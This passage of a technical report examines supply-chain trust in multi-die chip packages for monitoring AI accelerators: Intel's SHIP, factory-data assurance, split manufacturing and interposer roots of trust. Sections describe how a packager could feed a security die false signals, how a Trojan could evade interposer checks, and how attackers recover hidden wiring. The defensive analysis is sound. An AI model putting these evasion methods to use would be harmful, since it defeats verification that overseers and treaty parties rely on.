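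The makers also have to exchange design data. SHIP RF handled part of this through design kits, which are sets of files that specify what the factory can make and the rules a design has to follow. Intel worked directly with the converter companies to make their tiles compatible with its bridges and interface. In general, the packager needs to know where a die's contacts are, how much heat it gives off, how much force it can bear and how to test it. If a security die's design is public, sharing this information reveals no secrets. The accelerator's designer would have to reveal more, because anyone designing a die to monitor the accelerator has to know what the signals the die receives mean.

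Packages with several dies also need "known good dies", which have been shown to work before they are packaged. A company that puts one die in each package can test it roughly on the wafer and thoroughly after packaging, and loses only that die if it fails the second test. With several dies in a package, one bad die can ruin the rest. If three dies each have a 95 percent chance of working, only 86 percent of the packages will work. If each die has a 99.9 percent chance, 99.7 percent of the packages will work, but reaching that level requires much more thorough testing of bare dies, which are fragile and hard to make contact with. Intel also had to develop a special machine to test the radio connections of its finished SHIP packages at up to 40 GHz.

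Olofsson's slides list known good dies among the problems still unsolved by 2025, along with repairing a package after a die in it fails. For an expensive host chip, knowing that the companion die works matters more than the companion's price. Suppose an AI accelerator's other parts cost $5,000 by the time of assembly, and the accelerator cannot run without a working security die. Each security die found to be faulty after packaging then wastes $5,000. If 1 percent are faulty, this adds $50 to the average cost of an accelerator, which is more than the price of a $20 security die. If 100 in a million are faulty, it adds 50 cents. An accelerator company would therefore want strong evidence of quality before putting an unfamiliar die in its packages.

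All of this depends on a packager that will accept other companies' dies. Olofsson reports that no independent firm offers state-of-the-art chiplet assembly and that advanced packaging is not available in small volumes. *RFS1140 Direct RF System-in-Package (SiP)*, from the defense company Mercury Systems, suggests that packaging is easier to get for less demanding products. Mercury combines Jariet's converters with an AMD processor and advertises that it designs, manufactures and tests the module in DMEA-accredited facilities. Mercury designed neither of the main chips. Separating chip design from packaging in this way would help under a treaty, although accreditation would not make the packager any more acceptable to Beijing.

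Even a domestic packager may rely on foreign suppliers. *Heterogeneous Integration Roadmap for Aerospace and Defense (HIR-A/D)* (Lee and Blass, 2024) titles a slide about Pentagon grants "No Substrate Manufacturers Onshore." One grant gave Calumet Electronics $39.9 million and another gave GreenSource Fabrication $46.2 million to help them make substrates in the United States.

### Whom SHIP relied on

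SHIP reduced its dependence on foreign packaging plants, but Intel had a very large role in SHIP Digital. The table uses MCP1 as its example, and the third and last rows are based on the assumption that the package includes an authentication block like CEVA's.

| Step | Trusted parties | What they could do unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the dies | Intel and the converter's designer | Add a hidden function to their own die |
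| Fabricating them | Intel and any outside foundries | Alter some of the dies |
| Loading keys and firmware | Whoever prepares the host die | Copy the keys, or load altered firmware |
| Making the substrate | The substrate factory | Embed a bridge with hidden circuits that copy the data passing through |
| Packaging | Intel | Swap a die or change its connections |
| Testing | Intel | Pass a package that it has altered |
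| Checking in the field | Whoever controls the host's firmware | Have the host accept a companion that is not genuine |

Some of these acts would be much harder than others. A bridge normally contains only wires, so adding circuits would require a different manufacturing process and a source of power. The packager's part is easier because its staff handle every die and decide where each one goes. These staff are best placed to alter a package, and they also run the final tests that certify it.

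Poonjolai and colleagues report that the Pentagon and Intel had just begun to analyze threats at each stage of design, assembly and testing, but give no findings. The analysis was part of a wider effort to base trust on factory data rather than on Intel's word alone.

Loading keys into security dies before they reach the packaging plant, as SRI did with its dielets, could limit what a packager can do to them. If a treaty body loaded the keys, the first inspection would expose a packager that had swapped a die for a fake, because the fake could not answer a challenge. The packager would have to keep the genuine die in the package and feed it false inputs instead.

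It could do that by changing the wiring. A security die receives only the signals that reach its contacts. If the packager leaves some of the memory traffic off the bridge, or connects the die to a circuit that plays back harmless data, the die will accurately report what it received and sign the report with a genuine key, but the report will misrepresent the actual traffic. The accelerator's designer could do the same thing more neatly by building a circuit into the main die that sends false data to the interface.

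SHIP had no reason to solve this problem, because a radar doesn't work if its converter and FPGA are wired incorrectly, and the customer notices. An accelerator with a wrongly wired security die would run as well as before, or better. Normal production tests would catch accidental mistakes, but inspectors would need separate evidence that the security die receives all the signals it is supposed to monitor. They could run a known calculation on the accelerator and check that the die reports it correctly, though an accelerator that detected the test could send the die accurate data only while the test lasted. They could also take apart a random sample of packages, but this would be expensive at accelerator prices, and they would need the designer's cooperation to interpret what they found.

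### Intel and the US government

Intel was a large commercial company with modest military business when it won the SHIP contract. It has since become much more closely tied to the Pentagon, which also chose it for RAMP-C and Secure Enclave, two programs that brought defense work to its 18A process.

In August 2025 the US government also agreed to become a shareholder in Intel, taking a stake of about 10 percent for $8.9 billion. Of this, $5.7 billion came from CHIPS Act grants awarded but not yet paid, and $3.2 billion from money awarded for Secure Enclave. Intel still had to carry out the Secure Enclave work. The government received no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

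The U.S. government could see these ties as a safeguard. Intel packages chips in the United States, depends on the government's goodwill and already has arrangements for protecting secret work. If the government wanted a packager for security dies in the country's own accelerators, Intel would be an obvious choice.

Beijing would have reasons both to trust Intel and to suspect it. The formal terms of the US government's shareholding give Washington little say in how Intel runs its factories. Intel also has a commercial reason not to plant a device, because Chinese customers buy a large share of its products and would have cause to leave if they caught it. But the US government is Intel's shareholder, subsidizer and military customer, and it could ask Intel to tamper with a package without having a board seat. The tampering might involve a few people in one packaging plant, and a changed connection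 inside a sealed package would be hard to find.

This worry would remain if Intel packaged a security die that China had designed and loaded with keys. China would know that the die was genuine, but Intel would still control what it was connected to.

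## Quantifiable assurance: checking factory data

Giving staff security clearances adds little in the newest chip plants, where machines do most of the work, and many of those plants are abroad. The Pentagon therefore turned to the records a plant keeps while it makes a chip. Under a method called Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance, analysts working for the government would search those records for signs of tampering. Workers would not need clearances, but the plant would have to share its records, and the analysts would have to trust that the records were accurate.

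### From a delay to a laboratory

Coleman's panel, which reviewed the method for Congress in 2023, gives examples of what analysts might look for. An unexpected delay could mean that someone stopped a batch to alter it. A batch that the plant treated differently from the others might contain a different circuit. If the plant made more chips than its customer ordered, it may be selling the extra ones. Chip makers already watch for unusual variations to maintain quality, so most of the data exists.

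Suppose a foundry makes security dies in batches of 25 wafers, and each batch goes through 600 recorded steps. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.) Batches usually wait two hours between the machine that prints a pattern on the wafer and the machine that etches it. One batch waited 19 hours on a Sunday night, long enough for someone to wash off the pattern and print another from a different mask. An analyst could follow up like this:

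1. Check whether other batches waited too. If 40 of them stood in the same queue, the etching machine probably broke down, and its maintenance log should confirm it.
2. If only this batch waited, read the printing machine's log to see whether it printed the layer twice, and from which mask.
3. Compare the batch's line widths and electrical test results with those of its neighbors.
4. If the delay still has no explanation, hold the batch back and send a few dies to a laboratory, which strips them layer by layer and compares them with the layout.

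Most alarms will be false. If a delay this long happens by chance at one step in a thousand, 100 batches will produce about 60 false alarms. The analyst could wait for two warning signs at the same step, such as a delay and an unplanned change of mask. If each occurs by chance at one step in a thousand and the two are independent, the chance of a false alarm in 100 batches is about 6 percent. But they may not be independent, because one breakdown can cause both. Analysts in the Pentagon's pilot mostly reviewed one kind of data at a time, and Coleman's panel reports that finding connections between records by hand was very difficult.

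Comparing batches also fails if all of them contain the same change. If someone alters the layout before the foundry makes the masks, every wafer will have the altered circuit and no batch will look unusual. To find the change, analysts would have to compare the masks with the layout, and the layout with the original design.

### The GPS chip and the order from Congress

The method grew out of the military GPS receiver chip that needed a process no accredited plant offered. The receiver uses M-Code, an encrypted signal that is harder to jam or fake than the civilian one. To use commercial plants, the program's managers had the chip made without its military features and planned to add them afterwards. The State Department ruled that the chips, as manufactured, were not subject to the ITAR export rules. More than 80 percent of the managers' safeguards overlapped with the Pentagon's later draft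 guidance for the lowest level of quantifiable assurance.

A security die could use the same approach. The foundry would make blank dies, and someone else would load the keys and firmware later, so a spy in the foundry would find no keys to copy.

In July 2022 a congressional committee argued that quantifiable assurance was more viable in the long run than dedicated trusted foundries. It cited the GPS chip as a precedent and pointed out that commercial companies use the same kind of data while making millions of chips a day. The Pentagon had told its inspector general that it could not plan a transition until someone proved that quantifiable assurance was at least as protective as Trusted Foundry. The committee worried that this requirement was an "insurmountable hurdle", because any security model is hard to prove, and ordered the Air Force's chief scientist to conduct an independent review.

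The evidence was weaker than the committee suggested. A year later the GPS chip was still in design and verification, so no plant had manufactured it under the new safeguards. High commercial yields show that plants are good at catching accidental defects, but a saboteur would try to keep every measurement within its normal range.

Others were more doubtful. The defense industry association NDIA had already called quantifiable assurance and the related concept of zero trust "controversial topics" in *Zero Trust for Hardware Supply Chains* (2021). In August 2022, Rink's *DoD Microelectronics Policy, Standards and Guidance* quoted a senior Pentagon research official as saying that the method "has not been verified or validated". The Pentagon had recently formed a red team, a group that looks for weaknesses, to evaluate the method.

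### What the panel concluded

Coleman's 27 experts included Kerry Bernstein, who had managed SHIELD, and Andreas Olofsson, who had managed DARPA's chiplet program. The group met four times and presented its findings as a consensus. It heard classified briefings on threats and on gaps in protecting advanced chips, so outsiders cannot see all of the evidence behind its conclusions.

The panel said that Trusted Foundry relies on trusting humans, while quantifiable assurance relies on trusting data. It thought the Pentagon needed both. Factory data can give some evidence that nobody altered a chip, but it cannot satisfy rules about which nationalities may see a design.

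The panel also rejected the method's name because it believed nobody can measure or quantify assurance. A meaningful number would require knowing how often people tamper with chips, including when nobody notices. The NSA had been more optimistic in *DoD Microelectronics* (2022), which offered a "consistent and measurable approach" to these risks.

The panel said experts can still evaluate assurance from evidence, and recommended using assurance cases to do so. An assurance case states a claim, such as "this die contains only the circuit in the approved layout", and the argument, evidence and assumptions behind it. One assumption might be that the foundry's mask log is accurate. Under a treaty, an assurance case would show each state exactly which assumptions it was being asked to accept.

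Congress had also asked for a formal threat model. In the panel's model, the likelihood of an attack depends on the attacker's skill, the value of success, the weaknesses available, the time to exploit them and the consequences of getting caught. The model treats the risk that someone alters a part separately from the damage an altered part could do in a particular weapon. The panel aimed to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable", a standard from British safety regulation that requires weighing each precaution against its cost. It knew of no Pentagon program that had made chips with the aim of reducing risk regardless of cost.

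That standard suits a buyer who can decide how much risk to accept. Two rival governments would have to agree on the acceptable risk, even though one of them might benefit from a successful attack.

### The RAMP pilot

In 2023 the only Pentagon program developing the method was Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes (RAMP), led by Microsoft. For its pilot, BAE designed a processor for use in space and a chip that mixes analog and digital circuits, and Raytheon designed a digital transceiver chiplet. Intel manufactured two of the three designs on its 16 nm-class process, and GlobalFoundries manufactured the third on its 12 nm process. Design began in November 2021, and the foundries finished the wafers in May 2023.

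Both design teams and both foundries delivered the data the government asked for. They already collected all of it during normal work, except the country of origin. The pilot also found inconsistencies, previously undetected vulnerabilities and gaps in the design data. This is the best public evidence that the method can find problems, although the panel does not describe any of them.

The panel called the method a prototype, and the pilot left a lot untested:

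- It used only the lowest of three assurance levels. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* explains that the level depends on how much harm the country would suffer if the whole system failed or an enemy subverted it, and on how critical the chip is to that system.
- It covered design and wafer fabrication but not packaging, even though one of the chips was a chiplet.
- Analysts had not finished evaluating the manufacturing data when the panel reported.
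- The panel mentions no trial in which someone secretly altered a batch to see whether the analysts would notice.

The last omission is the most serious. SHIELD's planners had at least scheduled a test that mixed counterfeits with genuine parts. Without a similar test, it is hard to tell whether a method found no tampering because there was none or because it missed it.

The work was also short of staff, and data was hard to get. The Pentagon's pilots, including RAMP and SHIP, had the equivalent of about four full-time people working on them. Companies delivered data in different formats, and some owners of design blocks allowed only named individuals to see their files. Some design-software makers required secrecy agreements before anyone could look at their programs' output. The panel called sharing proprietary data a major barrier and concluded that the method would succeed only if foundries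 were willing to provide that data.

According to Intel, the similarly named RAMP-C began in October 2021 to give defense companies access to the 18A process and advanced packaging. Its customers included Boeing, Northrop Grumman, Trusted Semiconductor Solutions and Reliable MicroSystems. All four designed test chips and were due to discuss the experience at a March 2026 conference, according to GOMACTech's *Technical Program*. RAMP-C is evidence that military designers can use a leading American plant, but it did not test the checks on factory data.

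### The risk ranking

The panel rated each stage of a custom chip's life for the risk that someone alters the product and the risk that someone learns its secrets. The ratings account for existing protections. The last column applies the ranking to a security die.

| Stage | Risk of alteration | Risk of disclosure | What a security die adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | High | Depends on the program | A second design, though a small one that could be public |
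| Verification of the design | Medium to high | Depends on the program | Checks on the die and its link to the host |
| Mask making | Medium to low | Low | A second set of masks |
| Wafer fabrication | Medium to low | Low | A second production run, perhaps in an older plant |
| Packaging | High | Medium to high | Another die to place and connect |
| Testing of finished chips | High | Medium to high | Tests that the die receives the right signals |
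| Configuration | High | Depends on the program | Keys and firmware to load |

The panel rated the consequences of alteration as high at every stage, so the differences in that column come entirely from likelihood. It considered mask making and wafer fabrication the hardest stages to attack and therefore advised the Pentagon to spend its money on the other stages.

This is a problem for a security die, because the main steps it adds to an accelerator's production come at high-risk stages. A packager has to connect the die correctly, and someone has to load its keys and firmware. A dishonest packager or technician could defeat it without touching a mask or a wafer. Making the die in an accredited foundry would protect the stages that the panel worried about least.

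The stage at which attackers tamper with the hardware also affects how precisely they can choose their targets. A foundry worker who alters a wafer of security dies may not know which data centers will receive them, and the dies could end up in data centers on the worker's own side. A packager filling an order for one customer could tamper with only that customer's accelerators.

### Reasons to question the ranking

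Rekhi and colleagues agree with the panel about the danger from designers but seem to disagree about packaging, since they rule out new Trojans at that stage. The panel may have had other attacks in mind, such as swapping a die, but it did not specify in its slides what it expected a packager to do.

The panel is inconsistent about how risky the verification stage is. It names the stage among those at highest risk in one finding, rates it one level lower in its chart, and leaves it out of a later list of the riskiest stages.

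The ranking also focuses mainly on digital custom chips made with recent processes, and its low rating for fabrication applies to the most advanced plants. A security die might come from an older, less automated plant. The panel thought factory data would add little in old plants with no automation, because people do more of the work there and machines record less of it.

A more basic problem under a treaty is that the foundry's managers may be the attackers. An attacker inside an honest company would find it hard to alter a wafer undetected, because the foundry has good equipment and strong commercial reasons to notice. Managers who wanted the alteration could use the same equipment to check that it worked. The panel's rating for fabrication therefore applies mostly to spies and saboteurs inside an honest company, and much less to a company that a government has ordered to cheat.

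### From quantifiable to evidence-based

The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) recommended that the Pentagon keep developing quantifiable assurance. The committee thought the department would have to accept and mitigate more risk than before to get advanced commercial chips. It considered both Trusted Foundry and quantifiable assurance useful but found that they were not part of a comprehensive approach.

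The Department of Defense's June 2025 instruction on trusted chips uses the term "evidence-based assurance" and never "quantifiable assurance." It defines the term as justified confidence from a logical evaluation of evidence and data, much as the panel had recommended. It lists five kinds of evidence to consider: the handling of design blocks from outside firms, the chip's security features, test results, precautions against counterfeits, and the use of an accredited supplier. The list does not include factory records, though it is not exhaustive.

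Pentagon officials were still explaining the policy in March 2026, when they planned a workshop to teach it, collect feedback and practice applying it to specific cases. In August the NSA published its first recommended practices for custom chips, covering only the lowest assurance level. It had published guidance for FPGAs at all three levels by June 2023. Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development* reports that the accompanying catalog sorts threats into 18 categories and two more sets of practices will follow. Jamison says the NSA will rate each threat partly by the access and resources it requires and how reliably an attacker could aim it at a particular target.

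Rambus, which sells security circuits for chips, notes that the August guidance mainly covers packages with a single die. Multi-chip modules and 3D packaging are outside its primary scope, though parts of the guidance may still apply to them. Crum's slides show that SHIP's managers had planned to use quantifiable assurance for packages with several dies, but the RAMP pilot did not cover packaging. Quantifiable assurance is therefore least developed for packaging, the stage at which a security die would be combined with an accelerator.

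### When the foundry might falsify its records

The panel does not discuss the risk that a manufacturer falsifies its own data. The Pentagon has some reason to put this risk aside, since it can cancel contracts and prosecute American companies, and the companies themselves want to catch saboteurs. A treaty verifier, however, may have to rely on records from a foundry in the other side's territory, and that side's government could order the foundry to falsify them.

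The verifier could first check whether the records are consistent. A foundry could pass this check by copying the records of an honest batch and changing them slightly, which is easier than inventing thousands of measurements that fit together. The verifier would also know less than the foundry about what normal records look like, because each manufacturer closely guards its process.

A better arrangement would make the foundry commit to its records early. After each step, the foundry would send the verifier a cryptographic fingerprint of its records, a short number that changes if anyone edits them. The verifier would later choose some batches at random and ask for their full records. The foundry could not then rewrite those records undetected, and it could keep the rest secret. But it could still enter false information at the start, because fingerprints only reveal later edits.

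The verifier could catch some false entries by measuring the dies. Line widths and transistor speeds vary slightly from wafer to wafer, so records copied from another wafer might not match. A careful foundry would avoid this mismatch by recording the altered wafer's real measurements and omitting only the mask change. Coleman's panel suggests adding "canary" structures, which provide a separate check on parts of the manufacturing process. A verifier could design its own canaries and measure them after delivery, but a Trojan elsewhere on the die might not affect them.

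To find such a Trojan, the verifier would have to compare the manufactured circuit with the intended layout. If 1 percent of the dies contain an altered circuit, imaging 300 random dies gives a 95 percent chance of including at least one, though the laboratory would still have to recognize the alteration. Sampling would be practical for a cheap security die with a public design, but much less so for an accelerator with tens of billions of transistors and a secret layout. The inspection would work even if every factory record were false. Accurate records would help the verifier choose additional dies from suspicious batches, but the verifier should never use the foundry's records to exclude dies from the sample.

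Getting the records could be as hard as checking them. RAMP struggled to share data even among American companies and their own government. The United States has restricted China's ability to manufacture advanced chips since October 2022, and it would be reluctant to send a Chinese verifier detailed records from a leading plant because they might help Chinese engineers catch up. Records from an older plant that made only the security die would be less sensitive.

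Factory data would be more useful if neither state controlled the foundry. Each might then worry mainly that the other had recruited someone inside it, which is close to the problem the Pentagon designed the method to solve. The foundry would have a commercial reason to find any such insider, and both states could examine the same records and choose dies to inspect. They would still need to agree that the foundry's managers could resist pressure from either government.

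## Trusted dies and interposers beside untrusted ones

A foundry's records are weak evidence if its managers may have falsified them. Some engineers have therefore tried to limit what a dishonest foundry can do. One approach is to split a chip's manufacture between two plants so that the untrusted plant never gets the complete layout. Another is to assume that some dies in a package may be malicious and make them communicate through a trusted one. Universities have done most of this work, and much of it exists only in simulation.

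### Splitting one chip between two plants

A foundry builds a chip from the bottom up, first the transistors and then the layers of metal wiring. The lowest layers join neighboring transistors with very fine wires, while the upper layers carry signals across the chip. In split manufacturing, an untrusted plant makes the transistors and perhaps the first few wiring layers, and a trusted plant adds the rest. The untrusted plant's layout is missing the upper wiring, so anyone there who wants the full design has to guess the remaining connections.

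Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford proposed split manufacturing to DARPA around 2006, according to *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020). IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, turned the idea into a program called Trusted Integrated Chips. Polla's (2011) slides for prospective contractors, *Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC)*, set the goal of using the best foreign foundries with "near 100% assurance" that nobody had added malicious circuitry. The foreign plant would use 15 to 25 masks and the American plant one to eight. IARPA planned to start at 130 nm and reach 22 nm within five years, according to its October 2011 draft of the *Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC) Program Broad Agency Announcement*.

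The split makes several kinds of fraud harder. A foundry that runs extra wafers cannot sell the chips, because they lack their upper wiring. A thief gets only part of the design, and a saboteur has trouble telling which transistors are worth attacking. Polla also expected any extra transistors to be detected or "simply not powered", since the American plant would connect only what the design called for. This works best if the split comes directly above the transistors, because a plant that also makes the first wiring layers could connect a few extra transistors to their neighbors' power lines.

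A low split hides more of the design but requires a more advanced trusted plant. Polla points out that the first wiring layers require manufacturing as advanced as the transistors do. A trusted plant that could make those layers could probably make the whole chip, so the Pentagon would not need the foreign foundry. With a high split, an older plant can finish the chip, but the foundry sees most of the wiring.

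The method works physically. Perez and Pagliarini report that test chips had almost no manufacturing faults and lost about 5 percent in performance. One set of 130 nm chips used GlobalFoundries in Singapore as the untrusted plant and IBM in Burlington, Vermont, as the trusted one. GlobalFoundries later bought IBM's chip business, which put both plants under the same owner.

NDIA's *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017), an industry working-group paper, concluded that splitting chips between an untrusted plant and a trusted one had no near-term prospects. Each pair of plants in effect creates a new manufacturing process, which somebody has to develop and qualify. The plants have to align their masks, use compatible materials and share some of their most closely guarded information. Customers also want ready-made circuit blocks already proven in production,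 and a split process has none. Some members of the group worked for accredited suppliers, which would lose business if split manufacturing succeeded. But the engineer who led the group's work on split manufacturing came from Sandia, the laboratory that IARPA had chosen to coordinate its program's designs.

### Guessing the missing wires

Chip layout software places connected parts close together to keep wires short. An attacker can therefore guess the missing connections by matching each cut wire with the nearest plausible one. In more elaborate attacks, the attacker also considers which way a cut wire was heading, how much load a transistor can drive, and whether a guess would create an endless loop or make the chip too slow.

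Li, Knechtel and colleagues (2020), in *Attacking Split Manufacturing from a Deep Learning Perspective*, trained a neural network to do the matching. They assumed the attacker works at the foundry and has a collection of similar layouts but no finished chip to test. For each loose end, the network gets 31 possible matches, with measurements of each and small images of the surrounding wiring. It then picks the most likely match.

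The table gives the share of missing connections that various attacks recovered in standard test circuits. Li and colleagues reported the deep-learning results, and the rest come from Perez and Pagliarini's survey.

| Attack | Circuit and number of gates | Wiring layers the attacker has | Connections recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest partner (2013) | c7552; 3,513 | Not stated | 94% |
| Nearest partner, on a layout without separate blocks | c7552; 3,513 | Not stated | 42% |
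| Nearest partner, on a layout without separate blocks | b18; 94,249 | Not stated | Under 1% |
| Several clues combined (2018) | c7552; 3,513 | Not stated | 93% |
| Several clues combined (2018) | b18; 94,249 | Not stated | 17% |
| Deep learning (2019) | c7552; 3,513 | One | 11% |
| Deep learning (2019) | c7552; 3,513 | Three | 72% |
| Deep learning (2019) | b18; 94,249 | One | 5% |
| Deep learning (2019) | b18; 94,249 | Three | 24% |
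| Placement of the circuits (2016) | superblue1; 847,000 | Two | 5% |
| Machine learning (2018) | superblue1; 847,000 | Four | 3% |

The attacks do much better on small circuits and high splits, and their success also depends heavily on the layout. The 2018 attack that combines several clues recovered 50 percent of the connections instead of 93 percent when Li and colleagues ran it on their own three-layer version of c7552. A single success rate is therefore a poor guide to how safe another chip would be.

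Success depends on the attacker's aim. Someone who wants to copy b18 needs nearly every connection, so recovering 24 percent is useless. A saboteur may need to find only one important wire, such as one carrying a secret key, but cannot tell which guesses are correct. In the 2018 machine-learning attack on superblue1, the attacker's shortlist included the right partner about three-quarters of the time. Li and colleagues note that such lists could contain hundreds or thousands of candidates for each connection.

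An attacker who has a working chip can do far better. Perez and Pagliarini describe attacks that treat the missing wiring as a bank of switches and use a logic solver to find settings that reproduce the working chip's behavior. The attacks recovered a logically equivalent circuit in every case, including b18. This may not matter much to IARPA, because chips for spy satellites are not for sale, but it would matter for a security die in a commercial accelerator. The foundry could buy an accelerator and use it to work out the die's design before making the next batch.

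Memory is another weak point because it repeats the same small pattern many times, so the foundry can recognize it from the transistors alone and infer much of the wiring. A security die needs memory for its keys and firmware. Splitting the chip also no longer hides anything if somebody leaks the complete list of connections from the design company.

### What the defenses cost

Early defenses swapped the positions of some connections to mislead the attacker. On the benchmark circuit c7552, 49 swaps lowered the nearest-partner attack's success rate only from 94 to 91 percent. *Raise Your Game for Split Manufacturing* (2018) cites an earlier defense under which an attacker could still recover 87 percent of connections on average.

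Its own method gives the foundry a deliberately wrong circuit. Software swaps connections at random before it lays out the circuit, so parts placed close together often aren't connected in the correct design. The trusted plant then restores the correct connections in the upper wiring. According to Perez and Pagliarini, this reduced an attack's success rate on the c7552 circuit from 94 percent to zero, with less than 10 percent overhead in performance, power and area. Another method, which moves chosen wires into the upper layers, also reduced the rate to zero on that circuit, but added 17 percent to the area and 9 percent to the power.

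These results hold for the attacks the researchers tried, but a later attack might use different clues. One defense gives a stronger guarantee by making every gate indistinguishable from at least 47 others, even to someone who has the full list of connections. On a very small test circuit, it increased total wire length by 477 percent.

Splitting a system at the package is easier, because plants don't have to build on each other's wafers. A designer can divide a circuit among dies from different foundries and put the connections in an interposer made by a trusted plant. NDIA's working group thought this approach had merit for many projects. But the split hides little if the dies are standard products, because the foundry already knows what they do. For such dies, a trusted interposer is more useful for controlling what they send each other.

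### An interposer that checks memory requests

Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues (2019), in *An Interposer-Based Root of Trust*, proposed putting the security circuits in an active interposer under the other dies. They developed the design further in *2.5D Root of Trust* (2020) and argued that it would suit DARPA's chiplet program. New York University and its Abu Dhabi campus funded the work; the Pentagon did not commission or pay for it.

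The researchers assume from the start that the chiplets contain Trojans or run malicious software. Their example has four processor chiplets, each with 16 very simple ARM cores, and four memory chiplets that all the cores share. Every chiplet connects only to the interposer, which contains the shared data bus. When a core wants to read or write memory:

1. The core sends its request to a connection point in the interposer.
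2. The connection point adds the core's identity number. This number is fixed in the interposer's circuits, so a core cannot pose as another one.
3. The bus carries the request to a monitor in front of the memory chiplet. The monitor has a list of rules, each of which gives a core's number, a range of addresses, and permission to read, write or do both.
4. If no rule allows the request, the monitor drops it before it reaches the memory. The core gets an error message, and the monitor alerts a trusted core in the interposer.
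5. For a write, the monitor also compares the data with a list of restricted values. It can stop a core from writing a secret key into memory that other chiplets can read, for example.

The wiring prevents a chiplet from reading or altering traffic between two others, because that traffic never passes through its contacts. In simulations, the monitors stopped a core from overwriting another core's results, leaking a key, or clearing a marker that reserved shared data for another core.

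The check on restricted values is the weakest part. It searches for specific bit patterns, so a Trojan designed to evade it could scramble the key before writing it out. The address rules would still limit where the Trojan could write the scrambled key, but any chiplet with permission to read that memory could collect it.

Nobody manufactured the design, so its overhead figures come from simulated layouts. In the table, delay means the time a signal takes to travel the slowest path, which limits the chip's speed.

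| Version | Interposer process | Added circuit area | Added power | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 65 nm | 3% | 14% | 20% |
| 2020 | 90 nm | 9% | 13% | 1% |

Each row compares the protected design with an unprotected one. The silicon did not get larger in either version, because the interposer had unused space. Using an older plant that the designer can trust makes the design slower. In the 2019 paper, the slowest path with a 90 nm interposer took 36 percent longer than that of the protected 65 nm version.

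The overheads in the table for 2020 are for monitors with 16 address rules and 16 data rules each. Doubling the number of rules roughly doubled most of these overheads. The slowest path took 9.8 nanoseconds, which limits the clock speed to about 100 MHz. This is reasonable for simple cores, but an AI accelerator runs more than ten times as fast and moves far more data.

### Messages that get around the rules

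Larger processors keep copies of recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory close to the core. When one core changes its copy, the other cores' copies are out of date, so the cores exchange coherence messages to keep them consistent. *2.5D Root of Trust*, a June 2026 review by Williams, Nabeel and colleagues of their group's work, explains that the monitors from 2020 don't check these messages.

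A Trojan can use them to alter data it has no permission to access. It watches the traffic for its target address and requests exclusive ownership of the data there. The other cores discard their copies and send confirmations. After collecting these, the Trojan sends a false update that overwrites the original data in main memory. Each message is valid by itself, so the system keeps running normally.

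The remedy is to check coherence messages as well. A checker where each chiplet's traffic enters the interposer looks up whether that chiplet may use the address in the message, and stops the whole system if it may not. This protects the data, but it also gives a malicious chiplet an easy way to shut the system down. A second checker, beside the memory controllers, keeps announcements about an address from reaching chiplets that aren't allowed to use it.

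In simulations of a 64-core processor, the checkers slowed standard test programs by about 4 percent on average. The slowdown was larger for programs that often needed data from outside their caches. When several programs ran at once, the checkers sometimes made the system faster by removing unnecessary announcements.

Williams and colleagues also report that a secure active interposer can reduce total silicon area by 18.5 percent and power by 3.2 percent compared with an unprotected system on an interposer that contains only wires. The area saving comes from moving the network and voltage regulators out of the chiplets, so it doesn't measure how much area the security features add. It also requires chiplets designed without those parts, which a buyer may not find on the open market.

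The review concludes that the defenses stop all the threats it identifies, including a chiplet that times its own permitted requests to work out how busy other chiplets are. Such a chiplet breaks no address rule, and the description of the checkers doesn't explain how they would stop it.

New York University Abu Dhabi's cybersecurity center and a microelectronics security center at Purdue University funded the work, which is also university research and not a Pentagon program.

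### On the path or beside it

The interposer can block a request because the request has no other way to reach the memory. A security die placed next to that path can record the signals that reach it and raise an alarm, but by then the data may already have arrived. SHIELD's unconnected dielet could only identify the part.

| Position of the trusted circuit | What it can do | How an untrusted die could defeat it |
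|---|---|---|
| On the only path between dies | Block, delay or record traffic | Keep the activity inside one die, or disguise the data |
| Beside the path, with a copy of some signals | Record and report | Send the data another way, or supply false signals |
| In the package but not connected | Identify itself | Ignore it |

A die beside the path can gain some control by withholding firmware or a license, but only if the host's designer has made the host depend on it.

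Most proposals for multi-die packages put the root of trust in a separate chiplet, according to Williams and colleagues. They object that such a chiplet receives only the information that the network between the dies sends it, and that a Trojan in the network could bypass it. An earlier design, which the 2020 paper discusses, stacked a monitor on top of an ordinary processor and tapped the processor's internal signals. Those taps could reveal much more than an interposer can. But the designers acknowledged that because the taps were part of the processor, a dishonest manufacturer could have fed the monitor false data.

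A designer could also route all traffic through a separate security chiplet, which would let it block requests. Nabeel and colleagues considered this design in 2019 but warned that the chiplet might not be able to carry enough data. In 2020 they added that a trusted plant would then have to make both the chiplet and the interposer. The interposer would need to be trusted even if it held only wires, since an extra wire between two other chiplets would bypass the security chiplet.

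Even a die on the only path gets no information about calculations that stay inside another die. Suppose an accelerator multiplies two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers. Two million numbers go in and one million come out, while the accelerator does about two billion additions and multiplications. If it also used the same numbers for a second, secret calculation and kept the result, the interposer would carry the same traffic. A guarantee processor could repeat some of the declared calculations to check the results, but this would not reveal the extra one.

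Nabeel and colleagues' example system is unusually easy to monitor. Its cores cannot communicate directly, so even two cores on the same chiplet have to exchange data through the interposer. Their work does not cover attacks that stay inside a chiplet. A large accelerator die does much more of its work internally, and its designer could increase that share by adding memory to the die.

### Authenticating chiplets at assembly

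The interposer identifies a chiplet by where it is attached. If a dishonest assembler puts a different chiplet there, that chiplet gets the same identity number and permissions. To detect the swap, somebody has to authenticate the die itself, before assembly or when the package starts up.

Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues, in *ToSHI*, examine what a company that buys chiplets can find out about them. The survey comes from the University of Florida, with some funding from the US Navy's research office. It treats the package designer and the design software as trustworthy and almost everyone else as a possible attacker, including foundries, distributors and the final user. (It allows that some chiplet designers may be trustworthy, depending on their location and reputation.)

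The package designer cannot easily check a chiplet because it lacks the layout and test patterns, which the chiplet's designer has commercial reasons not to share. Measuring a chiplet's power use or emissions could reveal a Trojan, but only by comparison with a chiplet known to be clean, and there may not be one if the foundry is dishonest. Vashistha and colleagues conclude that only the chiplet's own designer can properly validate it. They found no general standard for this validation and no independent body to perform it.

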